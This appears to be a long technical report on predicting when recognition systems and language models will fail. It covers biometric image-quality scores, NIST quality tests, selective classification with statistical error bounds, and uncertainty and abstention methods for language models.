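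Henniger and colleagues also tried a simpler formula, which leaves out the different-person scores and divides m by s. They tested both formulas on 21,343 photographs of 250 people, taken from many angles and under varied lighting, with one good frontal reference per person. The false non-match rate was about 3% for one matcher and 5% for another, and it fell almost to zero once they discarded the 3% or 5% of photographs with the lowest utility. The simpler formula worked slightly better. Including the different-person scores helped find the photographs behind false matches, but Henniger and colleagues attribute those errors to look-alikes, which quality assessment can't prevent.

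The steep fall is unsurprising, for the same reason as with Best-Rowden and Jain's score. With one reference per person, m is the similarity score that decides the match, so the simpler formula ranks the photographs exactly as an oracle would. The experiment supports training a quality program to predict utility, but it does not show how well a program can do this from a photograph alone.

### Assigning a pair's error to one image

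A quality score describes a single image, but a false non-match involves two and doesn't show which one caused it. Suppose photographs A and B of the same person have a similarity of only 0.15. Comparing both with two more photographs of the person can show which one is the problem. If A has similarities of 0.65 and 0.70 to them, while B has 0.18 and 0.22, the problem is B. Henniger and colleagues recommend comparing each image with as many others as possible, so that no single comparison dominates its average similarity.

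The other solution is to use a reference image known to be good, so that a low similarity must be due to the new image. FaceQnet, a program that rates the quality of face images, was trained this way. The label for each training photograph was its similarity to a high-quality picture of the same person.

NIST's fingerprint program, NFIQ, was trained on collections that contained only two images per finger. For the first version, its developers tried to predict utility as a continuous number, but the predictions were inadequate, so they sorted images into five levels. For NFIQ 2, they used only two classes. The useful class contained images with same-person scores in the top 10%, and the other class contained images that failed to match at a strict threshold. NFIQ 2's score, from 0 to 100, is the estimated probability that an image belongs to the useful class.

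When Henniger and colleagues compared NFIQ 2 scores with measured utility, the typical error (root mean square) was 46.6 points on one fingerprint collection and 26.5 on another. They attribute these errors partly to NFIQ 2's two-class training. Discarding low-scoring images still reduced false non-matches on both collections, so NFIQ 2 is useful for ranking images despite the errors. SDD-FIQA, a face program trained on continuous labels, had a typical error of about 9.5 points on the face photographs.

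### Four ways to predict utility from an image

A matcher computes a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, from each image. Matchers usually compare two embeddings by the angle between them, where a smaller angle means higher similarity. The following methods all use embeddings, but they score a single image in different ways.

*SDD-FIQA* trains a program to predict from an image how far apart that image's same-person and different-person similarity scores are. The training label is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores in one set to turn it into the other. If every same-person score is higher than every different-person score, this distance equals m − n, the numerator of the utility formula.

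*MagFace* learns to score image quality without quality labels. The angle between two embeddings does not depend on their lengths, so the length can carry other information. Training makes embeddings longer for images that are easy to recognise, and the length serves as the quality score. These lengths generally range from 0 to 40, so a cut-off chosen for another program's scores is meaningless here.

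*CR-FIQA* learns to score images during the training of a matcher. Each person in the training data has a *class centre*, a typical embedding for that person. For each image, CR-FIQA divides the similarity to the person's own centre by one plus the similarity to the nearest other person's centre. An added layer of the network learns to predict this ratio from the image, so CR-FIQA can also score images of people who were not in the training data.

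Henniger and colleagues tested these three programs and SER-FIQ, which measures how much an embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off at random. With each of the four, removing the lowest-scoring photographs lowered the false non-match rate. CR-FIQA and MagFace best separated same-person scores from different-person scores.

The fourth way is *TransFIRA*, in which Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) replace the ratio with a difference. They subtract the image's similarity to the nearest other centre from its similarity to the person's own centre. If this margin is above zero, the image is closer to the right person than to anyone else, so zero is a natural cut-off. They copy the deployed matcher's network, add a small layer, and train the copy to predict both the margin and the similarity to the person's own centre, using labels computed with the original. In use, the copy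 needs only the image, and the original matcher stays unchanged.

### Ratio or difference

Tu and colleagues object that CR-FIQA's ratio distorts the margin. Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own centre and 0.8 to the nearest other centre, and another has 0.3 and 0.2. Both margins are 0.1, but the ratios are 0.9/(1 + 0.8) = 0.50 and 0.3/(1 + 0.2) = 0.25, so CR-FIQA treats two equally well-separated images very differently.

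The objection holds for a system that picks the nearest person from a list. A border gate instead compares one similarity with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the first image matches the right person and the second does not. A score meant to predict false non-matches should therefore rank the first image higher, as the ratio does. The first image could also match the wrong person, but that would be a false match, which the score is not meant to predict.

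Tu and colleagues found that the choice among the three quantities made little difference to ranking. They trained the same network on each quantity, using long-range surveillance footage, and measured the area under the error-versus-discard curve at a false match rate of 0.1%, where a lower area is better. The area was 0.1536 for similarity to the person's own centre, 0.1549 for the ratio and 0.1558 for the margin. The slightly better result for plain similarity is consistent with Henniger and colleagues' finding that different-person scores do not help to detect false non-matches.

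The margin's advantage is its cut-off at zero, but which side of zero a photograph falls on depends on who else is enrolled. Adding people to a database can only bring the nearest other centre closer, so a photograph with a positive margin among 600 people may have a negative one among 600,000. The cut-off is also exact only for the true margin, and an operator has only the predicted one.

### What TransFIRA achieved and what its successor corrects

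Tu and colleagues tested TransFIRA mainly on BRIAR, a collection of long-range surveillance footage. The matcher combines many frames of a person into one average embedding, which a few bad frames can spoil. The researchers dropped frames with a predicted margin of zero or less, then gave more weight to those remaining frames with a high predicted similarity to the person's own centre. At a false match rate of one in a million, the share of same-person comparisons that matched rose from 75.0% to 88.9% for a matcher trained on BRIAR. For an ArcFace matcher trained on web photographs, it rose from 8.5% to 59.8%.

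On IJB-C, a collection of web photographs and video, TransFIRA's gain over other quality scores depended on the matcher. At the same false match rate, TransFIRA raised the share from 24.4% to 86.0% for the matcher trained on BRIAR, while CR-FIQA, the best of the other scores, reached 37.1%. With ArcFace, TransFIRA raised the share from 78.8% to 87.2%, and CR-FIQA raised it to 87.3%.

TransFIRA also had an advantage on BRIAR because Tu and colleagues had trained its predictors on other people from that collection. In a further test with ArcFace, they only weighted the frames. The matched share was 26.9% with a predictor trained on BRIAR, but about 8.6% with one trained on web photographs, almost the same as with no weighting. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on similar footage, in addition to how TransFIRA defines its labels.

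The follow-up, *TransFIRA+* by Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), corrects two statements in the first paper. The first concerns how well TransFIRA's predictions on BRIAR agreed with the actual similarities to the class centres. The 2025 paper described TransFIRA's rank correlation of 0.86 as nearly double that of the best competitor, which it gave as "below 0.45", but that competitor reached 0.50. This comparison favours TransFIRA because Tu and colleagues trained it to predict those similarities, while the other methods were not trained to do so. In the fairer comparison by area under the error-versus-discard curve, TransFIRA had 0.154 and the same competitor 0.254.

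The second correction concerns blur. The 2025 paper showed four photographs that became slightly easier to recognise after light blurring. The 2026 paper says light blur leaves recognition essentially unchanged, which fits the averages in both papers. The mean similarity to the person's own centre was 0.634 without blur and with light blur, and fell to 0.487 with heavy blur.

In the same test, the predicted margin was too high on average even without blur, at 0.468 compared with a true value of 0.335. Under heavy blur it was 0.255, about three times the true 0.083. This is a problem for a cutoff at zero, because an image's predicted margin can be well above zero when its true margin is below zero.

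Tu and colleagues also tested the cut-off on security-camera video from two new sites, using whole bodies instead of faces. On the harder set, 60.2% of the frames with a positive predicted margin had a positive actual margin, compared with 19.1% of the rejected frames. The score clearly separated better frames from worse ones, but about two in five of the frames it kept did not have a positive actual margin.

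Filtering also left some people with no usable frames. On the harder set, the share of true matches that the system could score fell from 80.1% to 72.1%. Identification there was no better than when the system kept every frame and gave the better ones more weight, and on the other set it was clearly worse. Tu and colleagues therefore prefer weighting for identification, and recommend filtering where the system may abstain. A review desk is one such case, because a person can take over the rejected images.

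The body similarities in the predictor's validation data were all between 0.947 and 0.998, so using them directly weighted every frame almost equally. Tu and colleagues spread them out with an S-shaped curve, which improved identification because averaging depends on the size of the weights. The curve preserves the order of the similarities, so it would not change which frames an operator reviews first.

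### The NIST test

The experiments described so far used research matchers and collections chosen by the developers or other researchers. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests quality programs submitted to it on border-crossing photographs. In its main test, 15 accurate matchers, each from a different developer, compare webcam pictures taken at airport arrivals with high-quality pictures like those in visa applications. The quality programs score only the webcam pictures.

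NIST sets the matching threshold so that the average false non-match rate is 1%. It then discards the 1% or 5% of pictures with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the rate. Ideally, discarding 1% would remove every error.

That ideal assumes that all 15 matchers fail on the same pictures. At the other extreme, each matcher would fail on a different 1% of the pictures, so 15% of the pictures would each cause one matcher to fail. Discarding 1% of all the pictures, chosen from that 15%, would leave an average error rate of about 0.94%. Real matchers fall between these extremes, so some of the gap between a quality program and the ideal may be due to disagreement among the matchers. An operator who uses only one matcher may also see a different result from the average.

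The identity-verification company Daon (2025) announced that its program had the best result after 5% of the pictures were discarded, leaving a false non-match rate of 0.30%. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* confirms the ranking but gives no error rates, so the 0.30% is Daon's own report of its NIST result. A program from Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute, was best after 1% were discarded.

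For 10,000 honest travellers, a 1% false non-match rate means 100 failures. Discarding 5% of the photographs sets aside 500 and leaves 9,500. About 29 of those (0.30%) still fail, so the other 71 or so failures are among the 500 set aside.

| Photographs set aside | Number set aside | Failures caught | False alarms | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% at random | 500 | 5 | 495 | 95 |
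| Lowest 5% by Daon's score | 500 | about 71 | about 429 | about 29 |
| Lowest 1% by a perfect score | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The score catches about 14 times as many failures as a random choice would, but about six in seven of the photographs it flags would have matched. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* gives an "efficiency" of 14.01 for this result, consistent with the roughly 14% of flagged photographs that would have failed.

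Most of the false alarms occur because errors are rare. With 100 failures and 500 flagged photographs, even a score that caught every failure would produce 400 false alarms. If the matcher failed on only 0.1% of travellers, at least 490 of the 500 would be false alarms. NIST's second test uses photographs from self-service kiosks, with the same 1% starting error rate, and discards 20% of them. On average, at least 95% of the discarded photographs would therefore have matched.

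When poor samples are common, the larger problem can become the poor images that pass a quality cut-off. A German technical guideline for public-sector use sets the NFIQ 2 cut-off for enrolling index fingers at 30. Henniger and colleagues applied this cut-off to a collection with many poor fingerprints. Only about 14% of the discarded images had good utility, but about 32% of the images that passed had poor utility.

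An operator who wants to repeat the calculation locally needs a lot of data. Henniger and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that at least 30 errors must be observed to have 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. With 10,000 travellers and a score as good as Daon's, about 29 errors would remain, roughly the minimum needed to check the result.

### Reviews, retakes and stored photographs

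Review can be worthwhile even with a high proportion of false alarms. With the earlier costs of 50 for an error and 5 for a review, checking all 500 photographs costs 2,500 and prevents errors costing about 3,550, if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs in 4% of cases, those mistakes add 1,000, which raises the total cost to 3,500 and reduces the net benefit to about 50.

The failure rate is also higher among the worst photographs than the average for all 500. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*, discarding 1% of the pictures with a leading program left an error rate of 0.59%. For 10,000 travellers, that means about 42 failures among the first 100 photographs discarded. If Daon's score did equally well on its first 100, the next 400 would contain only about 29 failures, or 7%, which is below the 10% at which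 a review pays for itself, even with a perfect reviewer. At these costs, the operator should review the worst photographs and let the matcher decide many of the others.

These calculations assume that nobody would notice the failures without the score. At a staffed border gate, every false non-match appears as a "non-match" decision, which an officer can check. Checking all non-matches would find all 100 failures without stopping any honest traveller whose photograph matched, so a quality score adds little to the officer's decision at that point.

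The score is more useful where a failure would go unnoticed. In a watchlist search, a missed match looks the same as a search for someone who is not on the list. A poor photograph stored as a reference can cause errors for years, and NIST stresses quality control for these stored images. A reviewer who checks low-scoring photographs at enrolment can prevent failures that the matcher's output would not yet reveal.

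A score is also useful before the comparison, while the traveller is still in front of the camera and can be photographed again. Flagged photographs fail about 14% of the time, and a retake would be justified if it lowered that rate by only two percentage points, since a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. However, a second picture may not help if the cause is an old reference photograph or an injury to the face.

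An operator needs a different kind of program to tell the traveller what to change. NIST tests these programs separately, by how well they detect specific defects such as a turned head or an open mouth. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) expect operators to set a threshold for each defect and, depending on local policy, to reject photographs that miss it or send them to a person. An operator at a gate can use the utility score to select the photographs that need attention, and the defect detector to tell the traveller to face forward or close their mouth. NIST suggests switching to another biometric, such as a fingerprint, if a new photograph also scores badly.

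## Reading uncertainty from the model's output

A failure that nobody could foresee from the input may still be detectable from the output. In *selective prediction*, the deployed model runs on every input, and the system measures the model's confidence in each output and withholds any output whose confidence is below a threshold. The withheld cases can go to a reviewer.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies how much coverage, the share of inputs a classifier accepts, must be given up to make the classifier more accurate. It concentrates on noise-free problems, where some rule the classifier could learn gives the right label for every input. Training can then produce a classifier that never errs on the inputs it accepts, for example by accepting an input only when all the rules it could learn that fit the training data give that input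 the same label. Real data are rarely noise-free, so an operator usually has to tolerate some errors and needs to know how many.

### A threshold with an error bound

Chow's rule requires the user to state how bad an error is relative to a review, which can be hard for something like a car's autopilot. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user set a maximum error rate instead. The procedure takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, and a *calibration set* of new inputs with known labels. It looks for the confidence threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the error rate among accepted inputs below the maximum.

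The observed error rate is not enough to decide this, because the calibration set may have been lucky. Suppose that 300 calibration answers are above a threshold and 6 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%. To allow for luck, the procedure finds the true error rate b at which 6 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(300, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)³⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to 6

The observed error rate among accepted answers is 2%, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.9%. An operator who can tolerate a 5% error rate may therefore use this threshold, but one who can tolerate only 3% may not. More data would bring the bound closer to the observed rate. With 60 errors among 3,000 accepted answers, the observed rate is still 2%, but the bound is about 2.5%.

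The 5% is the chance of being misled at one threshold. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one has 20 chances to be misled. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each threshold and raises the bound for 6 errors in 300 from 3.9% to 5.5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by using a binary search, which tests fewer thresholds. They start in the middle of the list, move to a looser threshold if the bound is low enough or a stricter one if it isn't, and halve the remaining list each time. With 5,000 calibration images, this takes 13 steps, so they divide the 5% by 13 instead of 5,000.

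The confidence score was the network's highest class probability. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target error rate of 1% on accepted images, and at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the procedure accepted 78.6% of a separate test set. The network misclassified 0.92% of those accepted images. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the procedure accepted almost 60% of images and guaranteed that the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 98% of them.

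The bound is valid for any score, but a bad score leaves fewer inputs above a threshold that passes. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the model's top guess was wrong 10% of the time when inputs were selected by the largest class probability, and over 20% of the time when they were selected by a score that, like SER-FIQ, randomly switches off parts of the network.

### The same bound for language models

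*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this idea to question answering. The method runs the language model on calibration questions and records each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer was right. It then computes the upper bound at each candidate threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, it keeps the one that accepts the most answers. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

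Dong and Shinnou compared the exact bound above with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. Here n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the allowed chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. For 6 errors in 300 answers, the Hoeffding bound is 9.1% and the exact bound is 3.9%. They then split the data from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at random 100 times and set a target error rate of 5%. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any split. With the exact bound, four of the seven had one in every split.

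Their proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides δ by the length of the list. In their experiments they skip the division, arguing that the error rate changes fairly steadily along the list. They cite fixed-sequence testing, which permits this if the search stops at the first threshold that fails. But their published algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, so the proof does not cover the reported results. The mean error rates were still nearly always below the target. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With a target of 5%, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the mean error rate in those splits was 5.5%, as one would expect if some thresholds had passed by luck.

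The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that the model stays the same. It applies to the average over accepted answers, not to any single answer.

### Token probability, agreement and meaning

The bound needs a score, which can be computed from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Either score takes almost no extra computation. However, token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model may assign a high total probability to a fact but divide it among several ways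 of stating that fact.

Another signal is agreement among repeated samples. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its tokens, and measures how often the answers match. *Self-consistency* takes the most common answer, and the share of samples that gave it can be used as the confidence score. Counting matches is simple for multiple-choice questions, but for free text the operator needs a way to recognise when two wordings give the same answer.

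*Semantic entropy*, the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, groups the samples by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Suppose a model gives five answers to the question of where a composer was born: "Vienna", "She was born in Vienna", "Vienna, Austria", "Graz" and "In Graz". No two are identical as text. A second program checks which answers imply each other and finds two groups, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share:

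−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

| Sizes of the groups among five samples | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 60% | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 20% | 1.61 |

Entropy distinguishes the two cases with a 60% majority, but a simple vote share does not. With five samples, this count-based version of entropy can take only seven values, so many questions tie and the operator can't adjust coverage finely.

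*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on three models and three sets of factual questions, using each signal to withhold the same number of answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld for low token probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld for high semantic entropy. Semantic entropy takes more computation because the model has to answer each question many times. Dong and Shinnou used ten samples per question.

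### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Repeated sampling detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Any measure of agreement between the answers would flag them.

They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, the model always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The entropy of those answers is at most 0.69, the value for an even split, compared with 2.30 for ten different answers. A model that had learned a common misconception could give the same wrong answer every time, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, and not consistent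 errors like these. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that explanations can be statistically confident and still invalid.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, eight times. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and on 12 of those the shared answer was wrong. The majority answer was wrong on 33 questions in total, so more than a third of the errors showed no disagreement.

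### Having a second model challenge the answer

Sedoc and colleagues proposed testing the argument for an answer instead of the answer's stability. In *prover-verifier deliberation*, one model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must defend that claim and may change its answer. If the verifier hasn't decided after 12 turns, the attempt counts as rejected. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

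In the main experiment, Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the verifier. A stricter version required at least one challenge before the verifier could accept.

| Method on GPQA Diamond | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples, all in agreement | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |
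| Prover and verifier | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| Prover and verifier, at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |

Deliberation takes fewer calls than sampling, but it isn't a better filter by itself. Sampling beat the stricter version of deliberation on both coverage and accuracy. The standard version accepted slightly more answers than sampling with fewer than half the calls, but its error rate among them was almost twice as high.

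It is more useful combined with sampling, because the two methods make different mistakes. The stricter version rejected 8 of the 12 unanimous wrong answers and 27 of the 130 unanimous right ones. Almost a quarter of those 35 rejected answers were wrong, well above the 10% at which review becomes worthwhile under the earlier costs. The 107 answers that passed both tests included 4 errors, or 3.7%. With so few cases, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 8%.

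The verifier also has to know enough to find a weak claim. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the same two models produced the reverse result, with 15.2% of the accepted answers right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the accepted answers were again right more often than the rest, at 59.0% against 31.0%. An operator could not detect such a reversal from the verdicts alone and would need a sample of questions with known answers.

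The filter can also learn from labelled errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector on 8,000 answers from the model Qwen3-14B, each marked right or wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector had an average coverage of 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a calibrated filter based on the model's explicit judgement of its own answers. The error rate among released answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the calibrated filter. On a different set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and withholding every answer would have been better under the study's scoring rule.

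### Grading that rewards guessing

Failures would be easier to predict if models said "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

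They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right then gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point on average. Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, the same threshold that Chow's rule gave for an error cost of 50 and a review cost of 5.

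The arithmetic is sound, and a later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). But the argument does not settle how much of the guessing in current models comes from such tests. An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues provides some evidence. They trained models with two kinds of reward. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and the other also penalised errors. They then scored both sets of models on a scale where a right answer earns one minus the required confidence and a wrong answer loses the required confidence. Qwen3-14B scored 0.17 points per question higher on TriviaQA when its training had penalised errors. But it did not clearly outperform the original model with a calibrated filter, so penalising errors during training may add little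 benefit over filtering answers afterwards.

### Separating better answers from better abstention

Zhang and colleagues examined that comparison in detail. A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, and its error rate can fall for two reasons: it gives better answers, or it chooses better which answers to withhold. They separate these effects with an exact formula for the selective risk r at coverage c:

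r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. A is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, an error rate of 22.9%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 11 remain, and the rate falls to 15.7%. This further drop comes from the corrected answers, since the filter withholds the same questions as before, but it could be mistaken for better abstention.

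TruthRL is a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. Of the questions the TruthRL model declined, 84.3% were ones the original model got wrong. When a semantic entropy filter chose which questions the original model declined, at the same coverage, the figure was 84.6%. The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline, and TruthRL's advantage came from answering better.

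They therefore trained models only for accuracy and applied a filter afterwards. Their best filter was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity and on answers marked right or wrong. At matched coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower with the probe than with TruthRL, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

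The stronger argument for the separate filter is that an operator can change its coverage by moving a threshold, for example when a reviewer is away. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage stayed within a range of five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The filter does need maintenance, because accuracy training often made a model's own confidence signals less informative. The probe stayed more informative, partly because the researchers refitted it after training.

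### Changing the incentives in the prompt

Most operators can't retrain a commercial model, but they can tell it the penalty for an error. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would get +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Their prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The model received no actual reward. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to see whether the model had avoided an error or withheld a right answer.

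On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions under an ordinary prompt, and 53.3% of those answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56.4%, and 35.5% were wrong. It abstained on about 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and still answered about 81% of those it would have got right. However, keeping the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence gave a lower error rate, 32.3%. I-CALM did better than this method on the other two models, by less than one percentage point on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 5.6 points on Llama 3 8B.

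A model that followed the payoffs exactly would answer only when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.4, so its chance of being right, p, must be above 70%. Fewer than 30% of its answers would then be wrong, but none of the three models had an error rate that low. In further tests on GPT-5 mini, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure. The error rate among its answers hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%, although a model that maximised its payoff would then have stopped answering.

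So the incentives influenced the model, but it did not calculate its best response to them. An operator can use such a prompt to make a model more cautious, but should still measure the resulting error rate. These experiments don't directly test Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change the scoring of the tests that developers use.

### What the reviewer receives

Dong and Shinnou's results show how much work a threshold creates for reviewers. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 16.8% of CommonsenseQA questions. The table applies the average results with the exact bound to 1,000 questions.

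| Target error rate | Answers released | Errors released | Answers sent to review | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 865 | about 80 | 135 | about 88 |
| 5% | 661 | about 29 | 339 | about 139 |

With the 5% target, about 41% of the reviewed answers are wrong, compared with about 14% of the photographs flagged in the NIST test. The share is higher mainly because this model fails far more often than the face matchers do.

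As with the photographs, the choice of target depends on the failure rate among the cases that a lower target adds to review. Lowering the target from 10% to 5% adds 204 answers, of which about 51 (a quarter) are wrong, so the extra reviews are worthwhile at the costs given earlier.

All of these methods require running the model first, often several times. For a written answer, this only adds computing time and a delay, because a draft can wait until someone has checked it. A proposed payment can also wait if the software holds it for approval. But an AI agent that sends messages or deletes files while it works may do damage before there is a finished output to score. Sampling its behaviour five times would mean letting it act five times, unless the operator can run it in a copy of the real system. If an action can't be held back or undone, the decision to involve a person has to come before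 the model starts.

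## Asking the model whether it can do the task

A decision made before the model starts needs a pre-answer score, which could come from the model itself. *Self-knowledge* is a model's ability to tell which tasks it can do or which of its answers are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured both abilities in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, all much weaker than current ones.

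*P(True)* is measured after the model answers. The model is shown the question again with its answer and the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was fairly well calibrated, and it improved further on short-answer tasks when the prompt also showed several of the model's other answers to the question. The models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when judging their own answers than when judging a smaller model's.

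*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a score that a model is trained to produce before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the correct prediction was two thirds. They added an output to the network that estimates this probability from the question.

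*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so a score that carries no information gets 0.5. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. The same predictor reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on completing stories. Training on all of these tasks except the school problems raised the result to 0.853 on stories, 0.881 on Python and 0.752 on the school problems.

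Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The predictor trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly all the story questions, even those the model could answer. After training on four tasks, it went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on the school problems. An operator who sets a threshold from costs would therefore need to recalibrate P(IK) for each new kind of task.

### Asking for an estimate in words

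There are now three common ways to get a score from a language model before it answers: asking for it in words, reading it from the network's internal activity, or training the model to make the decision. Asking is the easiest and works with any commercial model.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they later solved, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

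In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts one at a time, each for a single coding task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. It could also see the outcomes of its earlier contracts. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

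By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts. Its profit rose because it had become more cautious, although its ranking of the tasks did not improve. An operator could make the same correction from outside by requiring a higher stated probability. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the main fault was in the estimates.

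That correction fails if the model gives almost every task the same estimate. In their work on capability self-assessment, Yang and colleagues gave 490 mathematics questions to models that had not been trained for that skill. Every model, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to attempt more questions than it answered correctly. Two small Qwen3 models delegated at most 2 of 722 programming problems, though they solved no more than 17% of the hardest ones.

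### Reading the estimate from inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. These numbers may contain information, missing from the model's written output, about how likely it is to succeed at the task.

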